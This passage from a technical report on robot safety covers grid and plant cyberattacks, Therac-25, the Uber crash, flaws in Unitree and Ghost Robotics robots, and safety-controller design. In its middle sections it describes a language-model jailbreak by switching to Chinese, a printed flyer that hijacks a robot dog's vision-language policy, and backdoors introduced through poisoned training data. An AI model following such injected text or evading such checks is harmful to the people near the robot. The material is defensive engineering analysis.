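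Most of the equipment behind the firewall still had the login details with which it had been delivered or installed.

| Equipment | How the attackers got in | What they did |
|---|---|---|
| Hitachi remote-control units | Default account | Installed corrupted firmware, which made the units restart endlessly |
| Mikronika remote-control units | Default login with full rights | Deleted the files on the system |
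| Hitachi protection relays, in two cases | Default account | Deleted essential files, so the relays shut down and could not restart |
| Moxa converters for older equipment | Default login | Reset them, then changed the password and address to delay repairs |
| Operators' computers, at some farms | Default password from installation | Ran software that destroys data |

The firmware attack succeeded partly because a digital signature check was off on every affected unit that supported it. The check, available in newer versions of Hitachi's software, shows whether firmware comes from the manufacturer and is unaltered, but the owner had to turn it on. Turning it on might not have been enough, because the check had a flaw that Hitachi fixed only in a later version. On the relays, the default account that the attackers used would have been disabled automatically if the installers had followed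 Hitachi's recommendations.

Changing the administrator password protected the operators' computer at some farms, where the attackers tried to break the password, failed, and left the computer undamaged.

The grid operator lost contact with the farms, but they continued to generate electricity. CERT Polska says that the attackers had enough access to disrupt generation too, but that losing all 30 farms would not have destabilized the Polish grid. The uninterrupted supply is little evidence that the two sites with disabled relays were safe, because a relay acts only when a fault occurs. Until then, a farm can produce normally without working protection.

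The large heating plant fared better. The attackers had been inside its network for a long time and had administrator accounts. Their data-destroying program got past the antivirus software, but a second security product had placed decoy files on the computers and raised an alarm when the program began to alter them. The second product stopped the program on more than 100 machines where it had already started. This layer worked because it reacted to what the program did and did not need to recognize the program beforehand.

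Manufacturing Business Technology's *Poland Energy Sector Cyber Incident Highlights OT and ICS Security Gaps* relays advice to install updates that allow firmware checks. Until the updates are installed, operators should plan for attacks that permanently disable devices, since recovery may require new hardware. CERT Polska found that the attackers' infrastructure largely matched that of the group Static Tundra. Security Affairs' *Cyberattacks Disrupt Communications at Wind, Solar, and Heat Facilities in Poland* links this group to Russia's security service, the FSB, and notes that other firms suspect a different Russian group, Sandworm.

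### A second Polish plant, reached through a wind farm

CERT Polska's *Follow-Up Analysis of the 29 December 2025 Energy Sector Incident*, published in August 2026, describes an attack that the January account did not include. The attackers stopped the steam turbine and the process water treatment system at a smaller plant that heats the homes of about 50,000 people. Unlike the attacks on the wind farms, this one interrupted production.

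The plant had a controller with a built-in mobile modem for exchanging data with the grid operator. The modem's SIM card connected it to a private mobile network that the operator ran for its own equipment and that was not open to the internet. However, any device on the network could communicate with any other, so devices at a wind farm could reach those at an unrelated heating plant.

The attackers entered a wind farm, took over its mobile router and searched the private network from there. They found the heating plant's controller, which still had its default password, and used it to reach the plant's control systems. They explored for about a week. On the morning of 29 December, they switched several Siemens controllers to stop mode and set passwords to keep the staff from restarting them.

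The staff reset the controllers and loaded backup copies of the logic, and no customer lost heat or electricity. The reset also erased the controllers' logs. The staff first blamed a contractor's mistake because maintenance work was under way. They began the repair at about 7:30, but the attackers stayed in the network until after 10:00. Similarly, the Saudi plant restarted in June with the intruders still inside.

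CERT Polska advises owners who cannot check how a private mobile network is set up to treat it like the internet. It also recommends blocking connections between devices on the network. Its survey found that settings allowing these connections were common in Poland, and the team believes the same is true elsewhere.

### Therac-25: the interlocks that had hidden a fault

The Therac-25, a radiotherapy machine made by Atomic Energy of Canada Limited, could treat patients with a weak electron beam or with X-rays. To make X-rays, it fired a far stronger electron beam at a metal target. A turntable moved the right parts into place for each treatment. If the strong beam came on without the X-ray parts in its path, it would injure the patient within a second.

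*An Investigation of the Therac-25 Accidents* (Leveson and Turner, 1993) compares the Therac-25 with its predecessor, the Therac-20. The older machine had independent circuits and mechanical interlocks that blocked the beam when the settings did not match. In the Therac-25, the manufacturer left many of these checks to software. The same computer set up the treatment and checked whether the setup was safe, so one programming error could affect both.

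Between June 1985 and January 1987, the machines gave six patients massive overdoses, and at least three died as a result. In Texas, the error appeared when an operator corrected the treatment settings quickly. One patient there received roughly a hundred times the prescribed dose. The dose monitor could not measure so strong a beam correctly and showed an underdose. The operator, who had grown used to frequent harmless error messages, pressed the key to proceed, and the machine fired again.

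Another accident happened because the software skipped a check of the turntable's position whenever a counter stood at zero, and the counter returned to zero every 256 steps.

The Therac-20 also contained the software fault that appeared in Texas, but its interlocks had stopped the beam and blown fuses, which looked like a nuisance rather than a narrow escape. The software's good record had depended on those interlocks. The manufacturer's safety analysis had also left out programming errors. The eventual corrections included a hardware circuit that could shut off the beam independently of the software.

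A learned policy can acquire a misleading record in the same way. During a year in which a robot hurt no one, its safety controller may have stopped it dozens of times. Anyone who wants to loosen the controller's limits because of that record first needs to count those stops and find out what caused them.

### The Uber crash: a working safeguard switched off

On the night of 18 March 2018, an Uber self-driving test car struck and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The car was a Volvo XC90, which came from the factory with a system that warned of collisions and braked automatically. Uber had added its own sensors and driving software.

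According to *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (National Transportation Safety Board, 2019), Volvo's and Uber's systems had separate software, but their radars used the same frequencies and could disturb each other. The car's brakes also had no rule for choosing between commands from the two systems. Uber dealt with both problems by disabling Volvo's emergency braking whenever Uber's software was driving.

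Uber's software detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before impact. It classified her in turn as a vehicle, an unknown object and a bicycle, but never as a pedestrian, and with each change it discarded the history it needed to predict her path. It detected an imminent collision 1.2 seconds before impact. To avoid braking for false alarms, Uber had programmed a one-second delay before any emergency response, so the car began to slow only 0.2 seconds before it hit her.

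The remaining layer was the person in the driver's seat, who had been watching a video on a phone. Uber had earlier reduced the crew from two people to one. The safety board named the operator's inattention as the probable cause. It listed Uber's poor risk assessment and weak supervision of operators among the contributing factors.

Volvo later simulated 20 variations of Herzberg's movement with the car's factory system switched on. The car avoided her in 17 and slowed to below 10 miles an hour in the other three. These were the manufacturer's own simulations, but they suggest that a much simpler system, which did not need to plan a route or predict a path for long, would probably have saved her life. Uber later changed its radar frequency, which resolved the conflict that had justified switching off Volvo's braking, and kept the braking active during automated driving.

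### The failures that recur

Four failures appear repeatedly in these cases. The hospital robot could suffer from each of them without any fault in its learned policy.

| Failure | Where it occurred | How it could look on the hospital robot |
|---|---|---|
| A network shared with the protective layer | Triton, Ukraine, the Polish farms | A program that can send speed commands to the wheels can also reach the safety controller |
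| Safety logic or settings that an intruder can rewrite | Triton, Stuxnet, the Polish relays | A stolen maintenance login is enough to raise the arm's speed limit |
| Shared, forged or misleading measurements | Stuxnet, Therac-25 | One scanner supplies both the planner's map and the protective stop |
| Protection disabled or left out for convenience | Triton, the Polish signature check, Uber | A technician mutes the scanner to get through a narrow doorway and forgets to restore it |

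The list comes from well-known failures, so it can't show how often separate safety systems work as intended or how likely a particular robot is to have one of these weaknesses.

The cases suggest first checking how safeguards are set on the running equipment, including the position of any key switch. The attackers at the Saudi plant and the Polish farms used sophisticated preparation, but a key in the right position or a changed password would have blocked important steps. A review of the design drawings would have missed both problems, because the drawings showed that there was a key switch and a password, but not how they were set.

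## What do flaws in robots' networks and firmware show?

The intruders in Poland got in through default passwords, shared networks and unverified firmware. Researchers have found the same weaknesses in robots, usually by buying one and searching it for flaws. Their findings show what an attacker could do, but are weak evidence of how often anyone has done it.

### Ten flaws in a robot dog

Universities, companies and hobbyists use the Go2, a four-legged robot from the Chinese company Unitree. In *Beyond Model Jailbreak*, Huang, Li and colleagues (2025) examined both the robot's language model and the equipment and services around it. They recorded Bluetooth traffic during setup, decompiled the phone app, altered requests to Unitree's cloud, tried prompts in different languages and probed the ports on the robot's body. They found ten flaws in three layers.

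| Layer | Flaw | What an attacker gained |
|---|---|---|
| Sensors and control | Every Go2 protected its Bluetooth setup with the same key, stored in the phone app | The ability to read and forge setup messages for any Go2 |
| | The opening message was identical for every robot | Acceptance as the official app |
| | The setup sent the owner's Wi-Fi password under the shared key | Access to the owner's network |
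| | The phone app accepted any server as Unitree's | The ability to read and alter cloud traffic |
| | Every robot came with the same simple password for remote login | Full control from the local network |
| Core components | The model refused improper requests in English but not in Chinese | Offensive or unsafe replies |
| | The phone app forwarded motion commands from any other app on the phone | Control of the robot's movement |
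| | The cloud assigned an unclaimed robot to whoever registered it first | Ownership of the robot |
| | The cloud could remove an owner without proof from the robot | The power to lock the owner out |
| Expansion ports | A USB connection let anyone read and overwrite the stored software | Lasting control, beneath every other protection |

Only the language flaw concerns the model's behaviour. In the published example, the robot answered a Chinese prompt with insults and role-play. Huang and colleagues argue that such a flaw could lead to unsafe movement in robots controlled through conversation, but their example contains no movement.

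Most of the tests were of radio links, apps and servers, so most of the flaws were found there, and the count doesn't show that a tenth of the risk comes from the model. Several of the flaws also exist because robots share a setup key. If each robot had its own, an attacker who extracted one key could no longer use it to read Wi-Fi passwords, imitate the official app or claim other people's robots.

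Anyone on the same local network who logs in with the factory password can replace the control programs or switch off safety software. The model's refusals cannot prevent this, because the attacker doesn't need to send the model any text. The paper's overview lists an unsafe Wi-Fi setting instead of this flaw, but its detailed account describes the password.

*From DDS Packets to Robot Shells* (Laflamme, 2026) describes two more flaws in the Go2, which Laflamme and a colleague investigated for seven days. In one firmware version, an attacker could send the robot a message without logging in and make it run a program with *root* access, meaning unlimited rights over the computer. In a later version, the two researchers reached the same component by altering the phone app's ready-made actions, so the robot received the harmful program from a trusted app. In both cases, pressing a button on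 the handheld controller started the program, so the attack could remain inactive until the operator used the robot.

### A humanoid taken over through Bluetooth

Unitree had already received a warning about its Bluetooth setup. IEEE RAS's *Exploit Allows for Takeover of Fleets of Unitree Robots* describes a flaw that Andreas Makris and Kevin Finisterre disclosed in September 2025. It gave an attacker complete control of the Go2 and B2 quadrupeds and the G1 and H1 humanoids. The researchers warned that an infected robot could find and take over others within Bluetooth range without further human help.

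In August 2026, Laflamme disclosed two ways to gain root access to the G1 EDU, which Unitree lists separately from the plain G1. The Hacker News' *Two Unitree G1 EDU Humanoid Robot Flaws Enable Root RCE* (2026) reports that the Bluetooth attack, catalogued as CVE-2026-76640, combined several weaknesses. The robot accepted the first setup message from any nearby device, without Bluetooth pairing. Later steps required that robot's secret key material, but Unitree's cloud service gave it to any valid Unitree account without checking who owned the robot. With the key, the attacker could use the Wi-Fi setup function, where a programming error led to root access.

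The attacker then controlled the computer that runs the robot's movement, cameras and speakers. Each weakness alone would have done less harm. The robot's key should have stopped a stranger even without pairing, but the cloud service undid that protection.

*CVE-2026-76640* (2026), the record of the flaw from Spain's cybersecurity agency, INCIBE, describes an attack without pairing or credentials. That is true of the Bluetooth connection, but the full attack Laflamme demonstrated also used a Unitree account. This was a small obstacle, since anyone's account would work.

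The other attack, CVE-2026-76639, gained root access on the same computer without Bluetooth. It required a wired connection or access to the robot's own Wi-Fi, according to *Hacking Unitree G1 humanoid robots* (Laskov, 2026). Both attacks therefore began close to the robot, although one also used a distant server.

Unitree added the ownership check to its cloud in July 2026, before the disclosure. This protected every G1 EDU at once, with no action from owners, but it did not repair the programming error on the robot. The Hacker News reported that an attacker who already had the key material could still use the Bluetooth route.

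At the end of August, nobody had verified which firmware version fixed either flaw. According to Modern Robotics & A.I.'s *Hacked robots and AI codebreakers* (2026), Laflamme says that Unitree released version 1.5.5.0 on 1 September. He says it reportedly blocks the Bluetooth attack, but he has not checked this himself. Each owner still has to install the update.

Laflamme also says that one infected G1 could infect another. He tested this on two robots in one room, which shows that it can happen but not how far an infection would spread through a hospital or warehouse.

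### A robot whose emergency stop anyone could send

Armed forces and security teams use the Vision 60, a four-legged robot from the American company Ghost Robotics. INCIBE's *Multiple vulnerabilities in Ghost Robotics' Vision 60* (2026) describes three flaws connected with version 5.5.0 of the robot's mobile app. The most direct was a missing login, which let anyone on the robot's internal Wi-Fi open its administration page, watch its cameras, steer it, change its sensors and send commands, including the emergency stop.

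A second flaw let an attacker with a modified app join the operator's session unnoticed. The remaining flaw let an attacker on the local network intercept traffic, disconnect the operator and stop them from regaining control.

A forged emergency stop command can leave a robot blocking an exit, or end a patrol when an intruder is nearby. Losing the ability to stop the robot may be worse. If the operator's stop command uses the same wireless link as the steering commands, an attacker who takes over the link also controls the stop. A rule that halts the robot when it loses contact wouldn't necessarily help, because the attacker can keep sending messages. A stop button on the robot that cuts power to the motors without using the network would still work.

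A Wi-Fi password does not always limit who can reach such a robot. INCIBE's *Multiple vulnerabilities in Ghost Robotics' Vision 60* (2025) reported that the app for version 0.27.2 contained Wi-Fi and remote-login credentials, which an attacker could use to connect even though they were encrypted. Someone who could touch the robot did not need the password, because its internal router gave a network address to any device on its external ports. An attacker could attach a small wireless access point to one of these ports and then connect from nearby.

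The same version also had no encryption or authentication in its control protocol. An attacker could record genuine commands sent over Wi-Fi or a mobile network and issue valid commands from another device. Both advisories state that no solution had been reported, and neither lists any exploitation by attackers. They describe different software versions nine months apart, but both report missing authentication.

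### What the vulnerability database can support

These cases could be a few badly designed products. A broader collection became available on 2 December 2026, when the Robotic Hacking Community, a group linked to the DEF CON hacker conference, opened a database of robot flaws. Modern Robotics & A.I. reports these results from its first analysis:

| Finding | Records | Share |
|---|---|---|
| All records: an attacker could use the flaw over a network or from nearby | 897 of 1,134 | 79.1% |
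| Robot records: usable over a network, with no login and no action by the user | 167 of 255 | 65.5% |
| Robot records: evidence confirmed a fix | 127 of 255 | 49.8% |
| Robot records: the group judged that serious physical safety effects were possible | 81 of 255 | 31.8% |

The 1,134 assessed records cover robots, drones and the AI software behind them, so the 79.1% does not describe robots alone. Only eight of the flaws required someone to touch the hardware. The remaining 229 probably required the attacker to already have some access to the machine's software, which is a separate category in the usual system for scoring flaws.

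With help from the security company VicOne, the community built the sample from publicly disclosed weaknesses, using data up to 16 November 2026. The published account gives few details of how the group searched for disclosures, removed duplicates or chose which records to assess.

The figures show where researchers have found flaws, but they don't establish that 79% of robots are open to remote attack, because public disclosures aren't a random sample of robots. Researchers can buy a Go2 more easily than a large industrial arm, and they can examine a Bluetooth link without permission from a factory. A record may also describe a flaw in a single discontinued product or in thousands of robots in use.

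The database had no confirmed fix for the other 128 robot records, though some of those flaws may have been fixed. It had confirmed fixes for 90% of AI software records. Robot makers may be slower to repair flaws, and they may also publish less about their repairs. Either is a problem for an owner deciding whether a particular robot is safe to connect.

The count of 81 records with possible serious safety effects is based on the community's own judgement, not on observed injuries or successful attacks. Whether a flaw can injure someone depends partly on how fast and strong the robot is and whether a separate safety controller still works.

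### When the attacker can change the safety settings

In 2017, Davide Quarta and colleagues at the Politecnico di Milano and the security company Trend Micro analysed the controller of an ABB industrial robot arm. They showed that an intruder could alter the settings that govern the arm's motion and falsify the state displayed to its operator. An operator who relies on that display to judge safety could then walk up to an arm that is ready to move.

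GCVE's *CVE-2020-10276* (2020), a public vulnerability record, describes a flaw in mobile robots from the Danish company MiR. Their safety controller, made by the German company SICK, had default credentials that an attacker could use to disable safety features. As with the forgotten key at the Saudi plant, a separate controller offered little protection once someone could change its instructions.

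A disabled protective stop, like the disabled relays in Poland, can go unnoticed until someone needs it. Staff therefore need to test the stop and compare the safety controller's configuration with the approved one, because they can't confirm the safety settings by watching an ordinary delivery.

The MiR record dates from June 2020 and does not show how MiR configures its robots now, or whether owners of older robots changed the password. A software update would not necessarily change the password on a separate safety controller, so the owner of an older robot would have to check the controller itself.

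Attackers need less expertise than they did in 2017. In *Cybersecurity AI*, Mayoral-Vilches, Ayucar-Carbajo and colleagues (2026) used AI tools to find flaws in a robotic lawnmower, a powered exoskeleton and a window-cleaning robot. According to IOActive (2026), a security company with a contributor to the study, the AI agent received only each product's name and access to the robot, with no documentation or earlier research. Alias Robotics built the agent and took part in the study, so it had an interest in a good result. Even so, a manufacturer can no longer assume that an unfamiliar protocol will keep attackers away for long. The same tools can help the manufacturer find the flaws before it sells the robot.

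### Checking who sent a command

Most of the forged commands in these cases would have failed if the robots had authenticated each message. Suppose the hospital robot and its handheld controller share a secret key k. For each command m, the controller increases a counter n and computes a tag:

t = MAC(k, n, m)

MAC stands for *message authentication code*, a function whose result, the tag, nobody can feasibly produce without the key. The controller sends the command, counter and tag. The robot repeats the calculation and accepts the command only if the tags match and the counter is higher than the last one it accepted. Changing "stop" to "go" would invalidate the tag, and a recording of an earlier "go" would have an old counter.

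This would block the copied commands in the earlier Vision 60 case. It would not stop an attacker from jamming the radio link, so the robot also needs a safe response to lost contact. The protection also depends on keeping the key secret. The Go2 encrypted its setup messages, but anyone who extracted the shared key from the phone app could produce valid messages for every robot. Huang and colleagues recommend a separate key for each robot, derived from a secret in its hardware, and a fresh challenge during setup so that an old response can't be reused.

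Programs inside the robot need similar protection from one another. ROS 2 usually carries messages through DDS, a communication standard with optional security functions. When engineers turn these on, each program receives a certificate that proves its identity and a signed list of the topics it may use. The hospital robot's camera program could then publish images but not wheel speeds. An attacker who took over that program could still send false images but couldn't drive the wheels directly.

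An unknown device would have no certificate, so it could not exchange messages with the robot's programs. ROS 2 leaves these security functions off unless someone enables them, and INCIBE found no authentication in the Vision 60's default setup. Even with authentication on, an access list that gives every program access to every topic would provide little protection, so engineers have to work out which messages each program needs.

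### Separating networks inside the robot

The hospital robot needs one connection to the building's Wi-Fi and others to its cameras, wheels and arm. If they all share one network, a visitor who gets past the Wi-Fi password can send messages to the motor controllers. Engineers can instead put the motors on an internal network that only the motion computer can reach, and place a small gateway between it and the rest of the robot. The gateway permits the few types of motion command the motors need and blocks logins, file transfers and changes to settings.

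The safety controller belongs in another zone, connected directly to its scanner and stop circuit. With a one-way link like the refinery's, someone who breaks into the main computer can't change the distance at which the scanner triggers a stop.

Separate networks also protect older motor controllers that can't check signatures. This separation does not stop an attacker who takes over the motion computer, because the gateway must accept that computer's commands. External ports need the same treatment as wireless links. On the Vision 60, plugging a cable into an external port gave direct access to the internal network.

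### Keeping the robot's software genuine

An attacker with root access can change the robot's programs to keep control after a restart. *Secure boot* is meant to prevent this. The processor contains a small program that nobody can rewrite and a way to identify the manufacturer's public key. When the robot starts, that program checks the signature on the next piece of software before running it. That software checks the next piece, and so on up to the operating system and the control programs. If a signature is wrong, the robot does not start normally.

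Huang and colleagues describe a USB route that let an attacker overwrite the Go2's stored software without any such check. Secure boot would stop the robot from running the altered version, but it wouldn't stop an attack on genuine software while the robot is running, such as the Bluetooth attack on the G1. Restarting the robot might remove the intruder, but the flaw would remain.

Updates need signatures too. The manufacturer signs each update with a private key that it never puts in a robot, and each robot verifies the signature with the matching public key. The public key doesn't need to be secret because it can't be used to sign anything. Encryption alone doesn't give the same protection, since someone who obtains the right key can read the updates and may be able to encrypt a false one. NVD's *CVE-2026-1442* (2026), an entry in the American vulnerability database, reports that attackers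 could obtain the key material protecting Unitree's encrypted firmware updates.

A valid signature can also belong to an old version with a known flaw. *Rollback protection* stores the lowest permitted version number in memory that an attacker can't reset. The robot accepts an update only if

signature is valid and v ≥ v_min

where v is the update's version and v_min is the stored minimum. After installing a firmware version that fixes the Bluetooth flaw, for example, a robot could refuse an older version even though the manufacturer had signed both. The disadvantage is that a hospital can't simply return to the old version if the new one makes deliveries fail. The manufacturer needs to be able to issue the old, working functions again under a new number, with the security fix included.

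The model's weights and configuration should go through these checks as well, because an intruder could replace the learned policy if only the operating system were signed. But the checks would not detect a backdoor introduced through poisoned training data, since the manufacturer would unknowingly sign the compromised model.

### Giving each robot its own cloud permissions

Cloud services can turn a flaw in one robot into a problem for many. Modern Robotics & A.I. describes how a researcher extracted a digital certificate from a Shark robot vacuum and used it to control a second one he owned. On models with the necessary hardware, he could get the second robot's live camera images, map and Wi-Fi password. The certificate correctly identified the first vacuum, but the cloud service also accepted it for commands to other Shark vacuums in the same region.

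The researcher observed more than 1.5 million serial numbers in one region over 24 hours, and about 674,000 of them gave a response associated with the command feature. He did not take over those vacuums, and there is no public evidence that criminals used the flaw. SharkNinja fixed the permissions in its cloud, so owners did not have to install an update.

Per-device permissions would let the hospital robot read its own deliveries and send its own status, but not command another robot. When an employee sends a request from a phone, the cloud service also has to check that the employee may use that robot. Unitree's service lacked such an ownership check in the G1 case. With these restrictions, an attacker who stole an account could still control any robot that account has permission to control, but could not use it to reach the whole fleet.

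### A correctly signed command can still be wrong

Suppose the hospital has all these protections. The robot runs genuine software, every message has a valid tag, and nobody has broken into the network. Then someone tapes a note beside the lift, and the learned policy follows it instead of the nurse's order. The policy computes an unsafe arm movement, which the main computer authenticates and sends to the motors as usual.

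The motor controller has no reason to reject this command based on who sent it. The tag proves that a program with the right key sent the message and that nobody changed it on the way, but not that the movement is safe or that the nurse wanted it. A hijacked policy's commands are still sent with the right key, so stronger encryption or a longer key would make no difference.

iThome's *【臺灣資安大會直擊】當Physical AI走進現實，一張傳單就可讓機器人出拳攻擊* describes a VicOne demonstration in which a robot dog running a VLA made a heart gesture when it saw a picture of a smiling woman. When researchers placed a printed flyer with text about combat in front of the picture, the dog raised its fist to punch instead. The flyer changed the model's output without a forged network command, so authentication would not have stopped the attack. One stage demonstration doesn't establish how often this would work.

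Model errors and backdoors also produce authentic commands. The Go2's phone app did the same after Laflamme altered its stored actions, because the robot received the commands from the expected source. A log of signed commands would help investigators confirm that the policy sent a harmful one, but they would need the camera images and the original instruction to find out why.

To stop the command, the robot has to check something other than who sent it. The motor controller can refuse a speed above its limit. If the robot is moving slowly but carrying the wrong medicine, it would need to compare the action with the nurse's authenticated order, which a signed mission could make possible.

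### A well-behaved model can be bypassed

An intruder can also bypass the model and send commands directly to the parts that move the robot. CISA's *Robot Motion Servers* describes a flaw in programs that run on industrial robot controllers and receive target values for movement. The flaw could let an attacker on an adjacent network run code on the controller. Researchers, including Quarta, found it in robots from many manufacturers. Both a learned policy on a separate computer and an attacker could use such a program to move an arm.

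MiR's mobile robots had a comparable weakness in their middleware. GCVE's *CVE-2020-10271* (2020) records that they exposed their ROS message network on every network interface, including poorly secured wireless connections and open wired ones. An intruder could publish speed commands to such a robot without involving the planner. Because the resulting movement was never in a plan, a second model that reviews plans would not catch it.

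The position of a check therefore matters as much as its quality. A check on actions as they leave the model misses commands that enter the network later. A check on the last computer before the motors would catch those commands if the intruder couldn't switch it off. On a robot like the G1, an attacker with root access to the motion computer could disable any check that runs only there. A speed limit in separate motor hardware would still apply, as long as the same login couldn't change it.

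## What can a safety controller stop without understanding the task?

On many robots, a separate piece of hardware called the safety controller enforces the speed limit. It compares a few measured quantities with limits an engineer set. It does not receive the nurse's order or any information about whether the gripper holds a box of antibiotics or a kitchen knife.

### Two channels that check each other

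Suppose a porter steps in front of the hospital robot. The safety-rated laser scanner detects something in its protective zone and switches off two output signals, which travel on separate wires to two processors. Each processor runs the stop logic and controls one of two switches. The motors can produce torque only while both switches are closed, so either processor can stop the robot on its own. When the brakes lose power, their springs close them.

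A second channel helps little if the first can fail unnoticed. One switch might stay stuck closed for months, and if the other then stuck too, the robot would keep moving. *ISO 13849*, an online guide to the standard of that name, describes a common two-channel design in which the channels monitor each other and the controller regularly checks its output switches. If the two processors' results differ, the controller treats this as a fault and stops the robot.

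A certified scanner tests itself, whereas an ordinary one might freeze and keep sending an old scan of an empty corridor. The robot can move only while the certified scanner's output signals stay on, so a broken cable stops it just as a person in the zone would.

The stop logic is also short enough for engineers to check in full. They set and lock the limits, although a default password can undo the lock, as it did on MiR's robots.

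Engineers distinguish three categories of stop. In category 0, the controller removes torque immediately. In category 1, the motor drives brake the robot under power before the controller removes torque. In category 2, the motors keep their power after braking, and the controller checks that the robot stays still. The hospital robot's arm might use category 2 to hold a box in place while someone walks past. Braking under power relies on the ordinary motor drives, so the safety controller monitors the braking and removes torque if the robot does not slow down as expected.

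### One dangerous failure in a million hours

ISO 13849-1 grades safety functions from level a to level e by how often they fail dangerously, meaning that they cannot act when needed. A fault that only stops the robot needlessly does not count as a dangerous failure.

According to a chart from Certifico, a publisher of compliance guidance, *performance level d* means at least 10⁻⁷ but fewer than 10⁻⁶ dangerous failures per hour. If a robot runs day and night, or 8,760 hours a year, its safety function would fail dangerously about once in 114 years at the upper end of that range and about once in 1,140 years at the lower end. A fleet of 1,000 such robots could have almost nine dangerous failures a year and still meet level d. Most would injure nobody, because an injury would also require a person to be in danger before a test revealed the fault.

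A refinery's safety instrumented system may go months without an emergency, so engineers measure its failures per demand. A robot's safety controller may have to act many times a day, so failures per hour are a more useful measure.

Level d is common but not universal. SICK's *More safety for humans and machines* explains that the previous edition of the industrial robot standard, ISO 10218, often required it for every function, while the 2025 edition bases each function's level on its risk. The new edition also divides robots into two classes. Class I robots, whose maximum force manufacturers must measure, usually need only level b, according to IBF Solutions' *New edition of standards for robot safety and collaborative robots*. The limit on dangerous failures at level b is ten times the limit at level d.

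Engineers calculate these rates from the known failure rates of a device's parts and the share of faults that its self-tests detect. To show by testing alone, with 95% confidence, that a device fails less than once in a million hours, they would need about three million hours without a failure, or 342 years on one robot. A learned policy has no comparable list of parts with known failure rates. Its errors come from how it responds to a scene, and nobody knows how often each scene will occur.

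### From the stop button to the scanner

ISO (2025), the international standards body, lists a robot's safety functions in ISO 10218-1. The table covers the main ones.

| Function | What triggers it | What the robot does |
|---|---|---|
| Emergency stop | Someone presses a button | Stops, and stays stopped until someone resets it |
| Protective stop | A safety sensor or another safety function detects a danger | Stops, and in some designs restarts when the danger has passed |
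| Speed limit | The arm or base moves too fast | Stops |
| Workspace limit | A joint or tool reaches a boundary | Stops, or hits a mechanical block |
| Force and pressure limits | The robot presses too hard against something | Stops or moves back |
| Speed and separation monitoring | A person comes closer than a calculated distance | Slows or stops |

The emergency stop is the only one of these that can catch a mistake in the task, because it can be pressed by a person who understands the task. If a nurse notices that the robot is handing over the wrong medicine, she can press the button even though the robot is moving slowly and touching nobody. But she has to be there, notice in time and reach the button, so designers cannot rely on it to prevent every accident.

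The other functions act without a person's input. An engineer could limit the hospital robot's speed to 1.0 m/s in corridors and set a workspace limit that keeps the arm folded over the base while the wheels turn. ISO separates mechanical, electro-mechanical and software-based ways of limiting motion. A steel block on a joint is crude, but nobody can move it by logging in to the robot. A software limit is easier to adapt to a new ward, which also makes it easier for an intruder to change.

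ISO 10218-1 also includes functions that limit stopping time and stopping distance. An arm keeps moving after a protective stop is triggered, and one moving fast with a heavy load may take too long to stop even when it is within its speed limit.

### How far away is far enough?

Speed and separation monitoring keeps enough distance between a person and the robot for the robot to stop before they touch. The calculation comes from ISO/TS 15066, a 2016 specification for robots that work near people, most of whose requirements ISO has since moved into the ISO 10218 series. *A Path for Realistic Human-Robot Collaboration* (2019) gives the formula:

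S_p = S_h + S_r + S_s + C + Z_d + Z_r

S_p is the protective separation distance. S_h is the distance the person covers before the robot has stopped. S_r is the distance the robot travels before it starts braking, and S_s is the distance it travels while braking. C allows for a hand or arm that gets past the sensor's boundary before the sensor detects it. Z_d and Z_r allow for errors in the measured positions of the person and the robot.

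At constant speeds, the first two terms are simple multiplications. If v_h is the person's speed, v_r the robot's speed, T_r the reaction time and T_s the stopping time, then

S_p = v_h(T_r + T_s) + v_r T_r + S_s + C + Z_d + Z_r

Suppose a visitor walks towards the hospital robot at 1.6 m/s while the robot drives towards them at 1.0 m/s. The scanner and safety controller take 0.1 seconds to react. The robot then needs 0.3 seconds and 0.15 metres to stop. The allowances add up to 0.2 metres.

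| Part of the distance | Calculation | Metres |
|---|---|---|
| The visitor | 1.6 × (0.1 + 0.3) | 0.64 |
| The robot before braking | 1.0 × 0.1 | 0.10 |
| The robot during braking | | 0.15 |
| Allowances | | 0.20 |
| Total | | 1.09 |

The safety controller therefore has to begin a stop when the visitor is 1.09 metres away.

This calculation does not depend on what the learned policy is trying to do. However the policy fails, the visitor and the robot can close the gap by at most 0.64 + 0.10 + 0.15 = 0.89 metres before the robot stops, and the other 0.20 metres covers reach and measurement error. Once the safety controller starts the stop, commands from the policy cannot keep the robot moving.

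However, the guarantee depends on the values used to calculate it. A child running at 3 m/s would cover 1.2 metres in the same 0.4 seconds, which raises the required distance to 1.65 metres. The safety controller also has to enforce the robot's speed limit itself. The next table assumes the same braking force at every speed.

| Robot's speed | Required distance |
|---|---|
| 0.25 m/s | 0.51 m |
| 0.5 m/s | 0.69 m |
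| 1.0 m/s | 1.09 m |
| 2.0 m/s | 2.12 m |

If a faulty policy drove the robot at 2.0 m/s while the controller used the stopping distance for 1.0 m/s, the robot would start braking more than a metre too late. A heavy load or a wet floor could also make it brake too late by lengthening the stop, so engineers need to measure stopping distances with the heaviest load, on the floors where the robot will work.

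The distance also has to be measured from the robot's nearest moving part. A scanner mounted near the floor could measure 1.09 metres from the base to a visitor's ankles while the arm reached half a metre beyond the base toward the visitor. The formula does not prevent the visitor from walking into a robot that has already stopped.

### Harm within every limit

The controller could work as designed and stop the hospital robot at the correct distance while the robot held a knife with the blade pointing outwards. A visitor who kept going would walk into the blade.

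Hot liquid causes another problem, because the stop itself can spill it. Stopping from 1.0 m/s in 0.3 seconds requires a deceleration of 3.3 m/s², about a third of gravity. Under steady braking, this tilts the surface of a drink by about 19 degrees. In a cup 8 centimetres across, the tea rises about 1.4 centimetres at the front edge, and sloshing can take it higher. A gentler stop would spill less but need a longer separation distance, so a lid is probably a better safeguard.

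A safety controller won't stop a robot from delivering antibiotics to the wrong room, because the delivery breaks none of its limits. The controller also has no information about who is standing in front of the robot. A contact that would leave a healthy porter unharmed might tear an elderly patient's skin or pull out an intravenous line. The ISO 10218 series covers only workplaces that exclude the public and admit only working adults. Its second part, on how companies put robots to use, also excludes medical uses and healthcare of a person (ISO, 2025). A hospital therefore can't assume that limits meant for a factory will suit its patients. It could set stricter limits everywhere, which would slow deliveries, or keep the robot out of rooms with especially frail people.

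### How the tool changes the contact limit

When a robot works so close to people that contact is part of normal operation, engineers limit the force and pressure of contact instead of trying to prevent every touch. Feng and colleagues note that ISO/TS 15066 lists the force, pressure and energy that the human body can tolerate.

Pressure is force divided by contact area, so a narrow tool reaches the limit with much less force than a wide one. If A is the contact area, p_max the permitted pressure and F_max the permitted force, the usable force is

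F = min(F_max, p_max × A)

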